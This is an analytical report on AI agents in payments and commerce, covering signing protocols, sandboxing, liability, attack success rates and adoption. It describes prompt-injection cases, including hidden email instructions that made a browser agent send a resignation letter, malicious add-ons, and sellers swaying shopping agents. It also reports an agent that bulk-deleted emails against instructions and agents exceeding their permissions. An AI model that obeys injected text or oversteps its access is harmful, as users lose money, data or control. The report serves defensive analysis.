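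All these rules came after smart devices were selling in very large numbers. They follow the order Schneier (2021) expected in *What Will It Take?*, where voters first demand better security and politicians then change what companies have to pay for. Schneier added that voters must believe in a better alternative, and that researchers should build one before there is market demand for it.

### Why weak security did not stop people

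In the value model, people stay away from a technology when their own expected loss, s·p·L, outweighs the benefit. Most email attacks take a few seconds of the user's time, and filters let few through. L is large for fraudulent payment requests, but these hit a small number of firms that can't easily do without email. The cameras used in the Mirai attacks caused large total damage, but their owners' share of it, s, was close to zero. Shoppers who paid by card also had a small s, because chargebacks shifted most of the loss to merchants.

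Powerful intermediaries also helped in both cases, although they arrived late. Google and Microsoft filter mail for much of the world, and firms such as Akamai and Google absorb floods of traffic aimed at websites. Their protection lets other people keep using weak systems, but it also makes those people dependent on them. The operator of a small mail server has little recourse if Google rejects its messages, and a website without such protection can be forced offline.

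The share of the loss that falls on a device's owner can change while the technology stays the same. If thieves learned to use home cameras to rob their owners instead of attacking distant websites, owners would bear much more of the loss and would probably demand safer cameras. People already use AI agents despite known weaknesses, but an agent with access to its user's bank account could lose that user a large sum in seconds.

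## How far these protections exist for AI agents

When an AI agent shops or banks for someone, questions that the payment industry had largely settled for human customers come up again. The shop needs to know who is buying, the bank needs to know what the customer approved, and someone has to cover the loss if the agent makes a mistake. Since 2025, payment companies, banks and AI developers have built counterparts to most of the earlier protections. Signatures are the most developed of these, while protection against losses still depends heavily on which company the customer uses.

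### Proof of which agent is acting

Shops have long tried to keep automated visitors out, because criminals use bots to test stolen card numbers, and a shopping agent looks much like one of those bots. Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 to help shops tell them apart. According to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, Visa vets each agent and then issues it a signing key of its own. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains how a shop uses the signature:

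1. The agent's software builds a line of text from details of its request, such as the shop's address and the time, and signs it with the agent's private key.
2. The shop receives the request and rebuilds the same line from what arrived.
3. The shop checks the signature against the agent's public key. If someone has altered the request, or copied the signature onto a request to another shop, the check fails.

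Visa said at the launch that the agent can also sign a statement that it has come to look up or buy a particular product, and can add data that help the shop recognize a returning customer. A valid signature shows that the request came from an agent Visa has approved, but not what the agent will do next. Microsoft's signatures for ActiveX controls had the same limit.

Mastercard's Agent Pay system ties an agent to one cardholder through tokens, the stand-in card numbers that phones already use for payments, according to American Banker's *Banks need to be at the table*. Digital Transactions reports that Mastercard and American Express are also adopting Web Bot Auth, a way for agents to sign their requests.

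No common standard exists yet. EMVCo, the body behind 3-D Secure 2, published a draft framework for card payments by agents in September 2026 and asked for comments by the end of that month (Digital Transactions' *EMVCo’s Effort to Reinforce Trust in Card-Based Agentic Commerce* (2026)). As in 1994, companies have launched several rival systems, and no one knows yet which will last.

### One purchase through Google's protocol

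Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, records what the shopper approved as well as who is asking. Google released it in September 2025 with contributions from Adyen, Alipay, American Express, Mastercard, PayPal and Worldpay, according to American Banker's *Amex tries to 'grease the skids' for agentic commerce*. Suppose a shopper wants a particular pair of shoes once the price drops below $100, and doesn't want to be there when it happens. Under AP2, the purchase goes roughly like this:

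1. The shopper describes the purchase, and the agent repeats back what it understood.
2. The shopper checks the conditions on a *trusted surface*, a screen that the AI model does not control, and approves them with a fingerprint. This creates a signed *checkout mandate* that lists the conditions and stays open.
3. A shop offers the shoes at $95. The agent requests an order, and the shop signs the cart as a promise to supply it.
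4. The order meets the conditions, so the agent closes the mandate. The shop keeps it as evidence in case of a dispute.
5. A separate *payment mandate* goes to the company that holds the shopper's card details, such as a digital wallet. That company checks that the agent may use the card and releases a credential for the purchase.
6. The shop's payment processor checks that the credential covers this order and passes the payment to the card issuer, which may also receive a signal that an agent took part.
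7. The issuer approves the payment, refuses it or asks for a further check through 3-D Secure, which the shopper has to answer in person.

If the shopper is present, the agent shows the finished cart on the trusted surface and the shopper signs for those exact goods. If a shop finds the instructions too vague, it can also require the shopper to come back and confirm them.

AP2 revives much of SET, the signed-order system of the 1990s, including its separation of what the merchant sees from what the bank sees. SET's worst problem was the setup it required of shoppers. Phones with fingerprint readers remove much of that setup, so AP2 may avoid the problem. It could still lead to the same standoff between shops and banks that SET did.

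*Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026), a post on the Bank of England staff blog Bank Underground, describes a mismatch that AP2's design also addresses. Payment systems are deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same result, and fraud controls and legal certainty depend on this, but a language model may respond differently to the same request. AP2 leaves the searching to the model but has the shopper sign fixed conditions. The $100 limit holds even if an attacker has taken over the agent, as long as ordinary software checks the order against those conditions before releasing the money.

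### Limiting what an agent can reach

The closest equivalent to the browser sandbox is the restricted environment in which many coding agents run. The operating system limits which files the agent can change and which websites it can contact. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing its coding agent cut permission requests by 84% in internal use. Like Chrome's file picker, this sandbox lowers the risk without adding work for the user.

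Agents that handle accounts are harder to confine because they need access to those accounts to be useful. *Trust Issues Could Make or Break Agentic Commerce* (Stewart Gloster, Dhamani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that manages a mailbox. It can read private messages, read text from strangers, and send messages. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", because a stranger can email the agent instructions to send out the private messages.

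Written instructions are a poor substitute for a technical limit. Summer Yue, a director at Meta's superintelligence lab, told an agent to ask for confirmation before acting on her inbox. The inbox was so large that the agent lost track of the instruction and began deleting emails in bulk. An agent without permission to delete emails could not have done this. The incident was not a failure of robustness, because no attacker was involved.

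Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that most large US banks limit agents to read-only access or are moving towards doing so, a restriction they already apply to budgeting apps such as Quicken. Such an agent can see a balance but can't move the money, though it could still leak what it sees.

The limit works only if agents use the channel the bank provides, and many log in with the customer's password instead. Mills's sources say banks often can't tell whether the customer directed an agent's actions, and some banks have responded by blocking outside agents altogether. These sources are mostly anonymous bank employees. Morgan Stanley, which has begun blocking agents, said on the record that it had not seen rogue ones on its platforms.

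### Vetting agents, add-ons and shops

Visa's vetting of agents resembles Apple's app review. Agents also use *add-ons*, which connect them to other services or give them written instructions for a task. Directories of add-ons vary widely in how much checking they do. Anthropic and OpenAI review what they list. ClawHub, the directory for a popular open-source agent called OpenClaw, at first let almost anyone publish. In February 2026 Koi Security examined 2,857 add-ons there and found that 341 (12%) were malicious. OpenClaw then arranged for automatic scanning, so the checks began after people were already using the directory, as on Android.

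Scanning is less effective for add-ons than for apps. An add-on can consist of plain English, and a harmful sentence doesn't look like a virus. A legitimate add-on can also deliver an attack. For example, a reviewed email connector will pass on a stranger's hostile message because it is designed to pass on messages.

Sellers get the least scrutiny. Most of the new protocols help a shop trust the buyer, and a fake shop can sign a cart under AP2 as easily as it can get the certificate that puts a padlock in the browser. The Green Sheet, a payments trade magazine, reports that the scam-detection service Ask Silver found fake versions of well-known British retailers among ChatGPT's shopping recommendations. PayPal has enrolled millions of its existing merchants to sell through AI services and treats their membership as a sign that they are legitimate.

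### Who pays when an agent buys wrongly

In September 2026, six banks (Bank of America, Capital One, NatWest, ING, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB) published principles for shopping by AI agents. They wrote that customers were keen on the idea but feared that an agent might buy the wrong thing, spend too much or lose their money to a scam, and did not know who would help them if it did. The Express Tribune's *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026) reports that the banks worried, among other things, that some agents ask for card details and type them straight into websites, and that an agent may steer its user towards a payment method with weaker protection.

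The banks want disclosure when an agent takes part in a purchase, safeguards for customer data, a choice of services that work together, and an auditable record of what the customer asked for, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026). They have a commercial stake in this, since they earn money when people pay by card and lose it when an agent chooses another way to pay. They are also late, because payment firms were already going ahead, as Pizzolato (2026) notes in *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?*

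American Express has made the clearest promise to customers. Luke Gebb, who runs its agent payments work, told American Banker that the company would cover errors involving the agent. American Express can promise this without negotiating with other banks because it issues cards and runs its own network. It made a similar guarantee for online purchases in 1998.

Since 24 November 2026, Wells Fargo's terms have allowed it to treat requests from a customer's outside AI tool as if they came from the customer (Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*). The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026) reports that several major US banks are making customers fully liable for wrong transfers by AI assistants. Wells Fargo's wording is milder, since the bank "may" treat requests this way.

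It's unclear whether these protections cover purchases by AI agents under American law. The $50 limit on credit card holders' liability applies to unauthorized use, meaning use by someone who had no authority from the cardholder and from which the cardholder got no benefit. An agent that the cardholder told to go shopping arguably had authority, even if it bought the wrong thing. For bank transfers, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act generally doesn't protect customers from a person they gave their login to, and it's unclear whether an agent counts as a person. The Act also bars banks from taking away the rights it grants through their terms. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group, lists the treatment of agents under both sets of rules as a possible gap, and lawyers who spoke to Law360 expect lawsuits.

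The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* surveyed 100 senior finance and risk staff at British online retailers. Most were preparing for agents, but far fewer felt they had the standards or guidance to act. The user's share of a loss (s in the first section's value model) can be close to zero or close to one for the same mistake, depending on how the agent paid.

### Where the comparison with SSL fails

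SSL solved the narrow problem of keeping card numbers from thieves on the network. A thief had to guess a 128-bit key to read one, and even a million times more guesses left practically no chance of success. Nobody can offer an agent's user similar odds against prompt injection, because it doesn't come from an eavesdropper. The attacker is often the person at the other end, such as the owner of the web page or the sender of the email, and encryption carries that person's hidden instructions to the agent unaltered.

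A shopping agent has to read a product page to get the price and description, and it has to judge from the meaning of the words which ones to obey. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, would probably never be fully solved.

Signatures don't help much when a seller misleads an agent. In the bakery example, a price limit or a look at the final cart would stop the $400 loaf, but a seller can also mislead an agent within the limit. Consumer Reports' *Takeaways from “The Race to Standardize Agentic Commerce” Webinar* mentions studies in which an item's position on the page, or claims written to appeal to language models, swayed an agent's choice. If an agent picks poor shoes at $95 for that reason, every signature is still valid. The shopper's signed mandate may even make a refund harder to get, since the shop can produce it as proof of consent. European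 banks have a similar problem when fraudsters deceive customers into approving payments.

Some security guarantees may still be possible. In 2025, researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich proposed a design called CaMeL, in which one model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A separate model with no tools reads the emails and web pages and fills in blanks such as a date or an address. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from. The software can refuse, for example, to send a file to an address that came from a stranger's email. On a standard test called AgentDojo, agents completed 77% of tasks with this protection and 84% without it.

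CaMeL prevents a hostile page from changing the agent's plan, but the page can still supply false information. The design also can't handle a request such as "do what this email asks", where the instructions come from the untrusted text. Netscape's engineers could encrypt everything between the browser and the shop without losing any feature of the web page, whereas an agent with a comparable guarantee has to give up some usefulness.

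### Attack success rates in 2026

Without a mathematical guarantee, developers have to measure robustness by attacking their own agents or inviting others to try. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., March 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants attacked 13 leading models. The attacks had to arrive through material the agent read, such as an email or a document. An attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it.

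Volunteers made 272,000 attack attempts, and 8,648 of them (about 3%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models were not reliably safer. These rates include many clumsy first tries, so they don't measure how likely a determined attacker is to succeed.

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows how much the result depends on the setting. An automated attacker tried repeatedly and adapted to the agent's responses.

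| Setting | After 1 attempt | After 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks | 0% | 0% |
| Operating a computer through its screen, no extra safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| Operating a computer through its screen, with safeguards | lower | 57.1% |

Attacks on the unprotected computer agent succeeded in 17.8% of test cases after one attempt and 78.6% after 200, so about a fifth of the cases resisted everything the attacker tried. If each attempt had had an independent 17.8% chance, about 98% of the attacks would have succeeded within 20 attempts. The single-attempt figure is the better guide to the risk for an ordinary user who happens on a hostile page, though it is too low because criminals can practise on their own copy of an agent before using an attack on strangers. The figure after 200 attempts is the better guide for someone an attacker has singled out.

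Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since, most recently in November 2026, so these rates don't describe the best models now available. The gap between coding and using a screen is likely to matter for longer, because an agent that uses a screen takes in much more material that strangers control.

### A $50 cap and an open mailbox

Whether an attack success rate is low enough depends on how much one successful attack can cost. Two agents with invented figures illustrate this. A shopping agent makes one purchase a week, which is worth $4 to its user and costs 50 cents in friction, and it can spend at most $50 in total. A mailbox agent saves its user $20 worth of time a week and costs $1 in friction, but a thief who controls the mailbox could reset the passwords on the user's other accounts and steal $20,000. Each agent has a 2% chance of facing an attack in any week, and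 nobody refunds the losses.

| Share of attacks that succeed | Weekly value of the shopping agent | Weekly value of the mailbox agent |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2.50 | −$381.00 |
| 5% | $3.45 | −$1.00 |
| 2.5% | $3.48 | $9.00 |
| 0% | $3.50 | $19.00 |

The shopping agent is worth using even if every attack succeeds. Blocking every attack would add only $1 a week in value, because the cap has already removed most of the risk. The mailbox agent is worth using only if fewer than 4.75% of attacks succeed, and cutting the rate from 5% to 2.5% turns a small loss into a clear gain. If security is a precondition for using any AI agents, it is most likely to be one for agents like the mailbox agent.

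People seem to like spending caps. In a payment firm's survey that Albu reported, 44.3% of respondents would limit an agent to €100 or less. A cap has to cover total spending, since an agent limited to $50 per purchase could spend $1,000 over 20 purchases. A cap protects each user better than it protects the company that pays refunds. A thief who takes $50 from each of 100,000 agents steals $5 million, in amounts that some victims may never notice.

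An email account has no spending limit, and a refund can't make a published email private again. The owner can still limit the loss by restricting the agent's tools. For example, the agent might be allowed to read messages and write drafts, but not to send anything, open links or see password-reset emails. If those restrictions cut its weekly benefit from $20 to $15 and the worst loss from $20,000 to $500, the agent would be worth $13.50 a week with 5% of attacks succeeding. That is more than the owner would gain by halving the success rate and leaving the agent's access unchanged.

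## How widely AI agents are used, and what holds them back

The hypothetical shopping agent in the last section was worth using even if every attack on it succeeded, while the mailbox agent was worth using only with good defences. If real users weigh agents in the same way, agents should already be common where a successful attack does little harm and rare where it does a lot. The reasons people give in surveys for holding back often don't match what software companies' logs show them doing.

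### What firms and consumers say

Okta, which sells software for managing logins and access rights, commissioned a poll of 150 IT and security decision makers in January 2026. In Okta's *Survey* (2026), 69% said security concerns were slowing their adoption of agents, and Okta called security a "deployment gate". But that answer could come from a firm that spent an extra week on a security review or from one that cancelled its project. The respondents are also responsible for security, so worrying about it is part of their job, and with only 150 of them, chance alone could shift the result by about seven percentage points. Okta also reported that 95% would feel more confident with Cross App Access, a protocol it promotes for controlling agents' access.

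They seemed more worried about what agents can access than about how well agents resist attacks. Data leakage worried 83% and agents with too much access worried 80%, and both ranked above prompt injection. These concerns overlap, since prompt injection can make an agent leak data. But an administrator can limit an agent's access today, without waiting for a model that resists attacks better.

*Most consumers aren't ready to let AI agents shop unsupervised* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes another Okta report, which surveyed developers and senior managers. More than three-quarters of North American respondents said their companies had agents in production or were building them, but only 22.1% of the organizations pursuing agents were moving at their intended speed. Respondents blamed the delays on a shortage of engineers and on identity systems that could not handle agents. Okta sells products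 meant to solve the identity problem.

The same report found that only 37% of North American consumers were ready to let AI make final decisions or handle routine tasks for them, but for most uses more than half were willing if they could approve or undo the action. In Visa's poll, trust also rose sharply when Visa secured the payment. Both sponsors sell the kind of protection that changed the answers, and both polls asked about something few people had tried. Surveys of web users in the 1990s also found widespread fear of online shopping, but the worries people reported did little to predict who bought.

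Security incidents don't seem to drive firms away from agents. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026) reports a survey commissioned by Zenity, which sells agent security. It found that 47% of the organizations surveyed had experienced a security incident involving an agent, and 53% said their agents sometimes exceeded their intended permissions. Yet 43% said more than half of their employees used agents regularly. Firms that use agents heavily have more chances of an incident, so these figures can't show whether any firm cut back after one.

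### What people use at work

Netskope, a network security company, can see which AI services its customers' employees connect to. By mid-2026, it found Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in 75% of organizations and OpenAI's Codex in 58%, up from fewer than 1% each a year earlier. These are shares of organizations, so a firm where a few engineers use the tool may count the same as one where everybody does.

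Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption and Risk Report* (2026) measures individual use of AI at companies that buy its data protection software. The share of their developers using AI coding assistants rose from 49.5% in December 2025 to 60.5% in May 2026, then fell to 55.5% in June. Cyberhaven and Netskope both count only their own customers, who have already paid for security, so their figures are weak evidence of how firms without such protection behave.

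OpenAI's totals are larger still. *被骂了一年的Codex，怎么突然爆了？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that Codex grew from about 600,000 weekly users at the start of 2026 to more than 5 million in early June. *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026), also from Huxiu, reports that OpenAI's agents had about 20 million by late August. Part of that last increase comes from OpenAI including ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks, in its totals from July onwards.

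A technology can spread this fast and still be slowed by security worries, so the 69% in Okta's poll may be right. But coding agents evidently spread without a solution to prompt injection. Coding is also where the value model predicts early use, because a programmer can inspect or undo an agent's changes before they cause harm. In Anthropic's tests, attackers had no success on coding tasks even after 200 attempts.

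Evidence on other kinds of work is more mixed. General desktop AI apps can read local files and carry out actions, and Cyberhaven counted 43% more users of them in June 2026 than in January. All of the growth came from Claude Desktop, which started from a small base, while use of ChatGPT Desktop fell by a third and Microsoft Copilot's desktop app lost four-fifths of its users. This looks more like competition between products than a change in how safe people think agents are.

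Few large firms have gone far beyond such tools. Gartner (2026), a research company that advises businesses on technology, surveyed 1,303 people at organizations with annual revenue of at least $50 million. Only 22% said their organization had scaled AI across several business units or adopted an "AI-first" approach. The question covered all kinds of AI, so the share that has scaled agents is presumably smaller.

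Neither Netskope nor Cyberhaven counts purchases, so their data cannot show whether consumers who say they would not let an agent shop for them mean it.

### Agents that employees bring to work

A good deal of AI use happens outside official deployments. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 54% of organizations had found between one and 100 unapproved agents. Netskope reports that 30% of people who use AI at work use only personal apps, and another 14% use both personal and company apps. The share relying on personal apps had been falling since 2023, but the decline stopped around March 2026. Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026*, based on a survey of 292 executives and 492 office workers, found widespread use of unapproved AI tools.

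The value model may explain why employees use agents despite the security risk. Suppose an agent saves an employee $20 worth of time a week but creates an expected loss of $30 through leaked data. If the employee bears only 2% of that loss, it costs them 60 cents, so they use the agent, although the employee and the firm together are $10 worse off. Like the owner of a hijacked camera, the employee bears little of the harm. A security chief who says that security is holding agents back may be describing the firm's policy accurately while the staff ignore it.

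Company rules seem to have some effect on AI use. In June 2026, Cyberhaven found that 42.3% of employees at companies with 100 to 1,500 staff used web-based AI tools, compared with 31.5% at larger ones. Cyberhaven suggests that smaller companies buy software more quickly and supervise it less. If so, the gap reflects how much security reviews and procurement slow adoption, though large companies also do different kinds of work. Most of these tools are chatbots, so the gap for agents could be wider or narrower.

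### Anthropic's staged release

Decisions to widen or restrict access are better evidence than surveys, because the company making them gives something up. The clearest case is Anthropic's browser agent, an extension for Google Chrome that reads pages, clicks and fills in forms using the accounts the user is already logged in to. Anthropic released it in stages and published attack success rates each time.

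| Date | Who could use it | Attack success rate with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 1,000 subscribers to the premium Max plan | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | All Max subscribers | 1.4% with the best model |
| 2026 | Subscribers to every paid plan | 0% to 0.3% for the newest models, on a harder test |

Anthropic tied each step in releasing its Chrome extension to robustness against attacks. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, it said it wanted to get attack rates "much closer to zero" before releasing the extension more widely. During the pilot, it blocked the agent from financial websites and asked users to confirm purchases. In November, Anthropic wrote that improved robustness had "informed our decision to expand" access. In *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, it said its defences had given it the confidence to go further.

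Anthropic markets itself on safety and so has reason to give this account, but its conduct is consistent with it. It kept would-be users on a waiting list while competitors were already offering browser agents. The list also suggests that Anthropic itself was limiting use and that some customers would have used the agent at an 11.2% attack success rate. Simon Willison thought they should not. He called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that such an agent should be released without completely reliable protection.

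The three rates in the table come from different tests. The first covered 123 test cases, and the second used an automated attacker that got 100 attempts in each setting. On the second test, an older model with the pilot's safeguards let through 10.7% of attacks, so the fall to 1.4% was real. For the third release, Anthropic replaced its original test with stronger attacks from professional testers, because no attack in the original test still succeeded against its newest models.

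Those attacks exposed a weakness in the November release. Claude Opus 4.5, the model behind the 1.4% figure, failed against 17.6% of them without safeguards and 16.7% with the best safeguards available that November. Other details of the testing had also changed, so the figures are not strictly comparable. But Anthropic had widened access based on a failure rate that was about twelve times higher under the later attacks. A company that holds a product back until it passes its own test still can't know how the product will fare against attacks that nobody has invented yet.

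The later release also let people entrust more to the agent. Users had been approving its actions one at a time. Now a second piece of software compares each planned action with the user's request and blocks it if they don't match, so the agent can continue by itself. This protection reduced friction for users, unlike the extra identity checks at online checkouts, which added it. Anthropic still bars the agent from some sensitive types of site and warns that the chance of a successful attack is above zero.

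Anthropic did not say how many people used the extension at each stage, so it is impossible to tell whether subscribers with access used it more as the attack rate fell.

### OpenAI's browser and Gartner's advice

OpenAI accepted more risk in October 2025 when it released Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent that could act in the user's accounts. Two months later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described an attack that the company's automated testing had found. The attacker sends the user an email containing hidden instructions. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the email and sends a resignation letter to the user's chief executive.

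OpenAI trained the agent to resist such attacks and sent the update to all Atlas users. In the same post, it conceded that prompt injection would probably never be fully solved, but it left the agent switched on. It advised users to stay logged out of accounts the agent did not need, check confirmation requests carefully and avoid vague instructions such as "take whatever action is needed". Many users may not follow this advice, given that few Android users read the permission lists.

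Some employees downloaded Atlas without waiting for better security. In the weeks after the launch, Cyberhaven found that 27.7% of enterprises had at least one employee who had downloaded it, and that it was on 1.7% of company Macs. Atlas had 62 times as many corporate downloads as Comet, a similar browser that the AI company Perplexity had released in July. The difference is probably due more to ChatGPT's fame than to security.

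In December 2025 Gartner said that chief information security officers "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future", according to TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* reports that the analysts were worried about prompt injection and stolen passwords, but also about agents making expensive mistakes with company purchases and employees letting the browser complete their security training. More robust agents would solve only some of these problems.

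There seem to be no published figures on how many companies followed the advice, and Cyberhaven's count predates it. Palo Alto Networks' *AI and the New Browser Security Landscape* describes a vicious circle in which reports of new threats stall business use, so the promised gains stay unproven and firms have less reason to take the risk. That is plausible, but Palo Alto Networks sells browser security. A simple test would be to compare how many companies blocked Atlas before and after December, and firms such as Netskope probably have the data.

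OpenAI closed its Atlas browser on 9 August 2026, but not, by its own account, because of these risks. Its *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* says it was moving the browser agent into ChatGPT and Codex. *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (Stan, 2026) attributes the closure to a plan to merge several products into one app and cut side projects while competing with Anthropic. The move made the agent available to more people than before. The new app has a browser that can log in to accounts, and agents can also work through a second browser on OpenAI's servers.

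### OpenClaw

OpenClaw spread without a company deciding when it was safe enough. It is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, takes orders through messaging apps, and can run commands, change files and control a browser. ClawBeat's *Peter Steinberger Almost Deleted OpenClaw. Then 4.7 Million People Downloaded It* (2026) says its creator built it in an hour and people later downloaded it 4.7 million times in one week. It became popular between late 2025 and early 2026, and more than 390,000 people have bookmarked it on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to ClawBeat's *Why Everyone Stopped Talking About OpenClaw?* (2026).

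These numbers may be unreliable because ClawBeat's pages are AI-generated summaries of other articles. Downloads also overstate the number of users, because one person or automated system can download a program many times. Even if the true figures are several times smaller, very many people gave an agent control of their computers.

OpenClaw had serious security problems. It checked permissions in its own code instead of having the operating system confine it. More than 135,000 copies were reachable from the internet and open to a flaw that let outsiders run commands on the owner's machine. Malicious add-ons also got into its directory. Companies banned the program and regulators stepped in.

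These events don't show that people kept installing OpenClaw after hearing about the dangers. The flaw's official catalogue number dates from 2026, and much of the rise had already happened by the time Koi Security reported the malicious add-ons that February. ClawBeat says public discussion then stopped abruptly, and blames security, frequent breaking changes and the cost of an agent that calls a paid AI model all day. If people did give up on OpenClaw, any of these could have been the reason.

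Demand for this type of agent persisted. In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, a personal agent for tasks such as planning trips and tracking expenses, and acknowledged that OpenClaw had heavily inspired it. ClawBeat's *Meta's AI agent Muse draws 500,000 users in a week* (2026) reports more than half a million users in the first week, all in the United States. People could get Muse through WhatsApp and Apple's App Store, so they did not have to install and maintain the software themselves.

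Individual enthusiasts accepted an unconfined agent, much as the first online shoppers bought without encryption, but larger organizations wanted protection before they committed. OpenClaw now belongs to a foundation, which offers companies a version that runs in an isolated environment, holds actions for approval and undergoes outside audits. By November 2026 the foundation was seeking business customers, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw at one* (2026).

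### Better models over the same period

Agents also became far more capable while their defences improved. The evaluation group METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours on mostly software tasks, compared with about one hour in March 2025. Even with no change in security, an agent that can finish several days' work would attract more users than one that can finish only an hour's.

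OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026, and within days its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that use of its agents had grown 2.5-fold in a week, according to 董's *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The better model may not explain all of that growth. On the day of the release, OpenAI merged Codex into the ChatGPT desktop app, which made it easier to reach, and launched ChatGPT Work. It also loosened limits on how much each subscriber could use the agents, which was in effect a price cut.

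虎嗅网's June article gives much the same reasons for the earlier growth: better models, a desktop app, new abilities such as operating a computer, and generous free use. It does not include better resistance to attacks among them. It lists reliability as an obstacle, especially in heavily regulated industries, and says that the cost of running agents is high and hard to predict.

Computing power also limited use. Traffic to OpenAI's agents doubled within 48 hours of the July launch, and the company had to reduce the amount of text the model could handle at once. When Claude Code's growth slowed to 5.2% in four weeks that summer, 虎嗅网 said this was because most of the developers who were easy to win over already used it.

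In an invented example that combines capability with robustness, a task is worth $10 to the user if the agent succeeds, and a failure costs $4 to clean up. Friction costs 50 cents. The agent has a 1% chance of meeting an attack, and the user bears the whole loss if the attack succeeds. The table gives the value of each task to the user.

| Tasks completed | Attacks that succeed | Value if an attack costs $300 | Value if an attack costs $20,000 |
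|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | −$0.60 | −$20.30 |
| 30% | 1% | −$0.33 | −$2.30 |
| 80% | 10% | $6.40 | −$13.30 |
| 80% | 1% | $6.67 | $4.70 |

If an attack costs the user $300, the strong agent is worth using whether or not it is robust, and the weak one isn't worth using either way. If an attack costs $20,000, an agent is worth using only if it is both strong and robust. The growth of coding agents, where attacks have mostly failed and mistakes are easy to undo, would then be due mainly to capability. Robustness would matter most for agents that handle money or private messages, which have the least usage data.

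No published study appears to separate the effect of robustness on agent use from the effects of capability, price or liability. Comparing Anthropic's releases can't isolate the effect of robustness, because its models became more capable and more resistant to attacks at the same time. On the newer test, without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 3.8% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 17.6% against Opus 4.5, but Opus 5 was also the stronger model in general.

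An AI company could easily run the experiment by giving a random half of its users stronger safeguards and comparing which tasks each group delegated. Google did something similar when it hid company names from some Chrome users. The company would need to tell users about the stronger safeguards, because they can't respond to protection they don't know about, such as Site Isolation.

Liability may be easier to study from outside. American Express promises to cover agents' errors, while Wells Fargo's new terms may leave customers responsible for them. If agent use among Wells Fargo customers falls behind that at similar banks over the coming months, it would suggest that people pay attention to who bears the loss. If it doesn't, the most likely explanation is that few customers read the terms.
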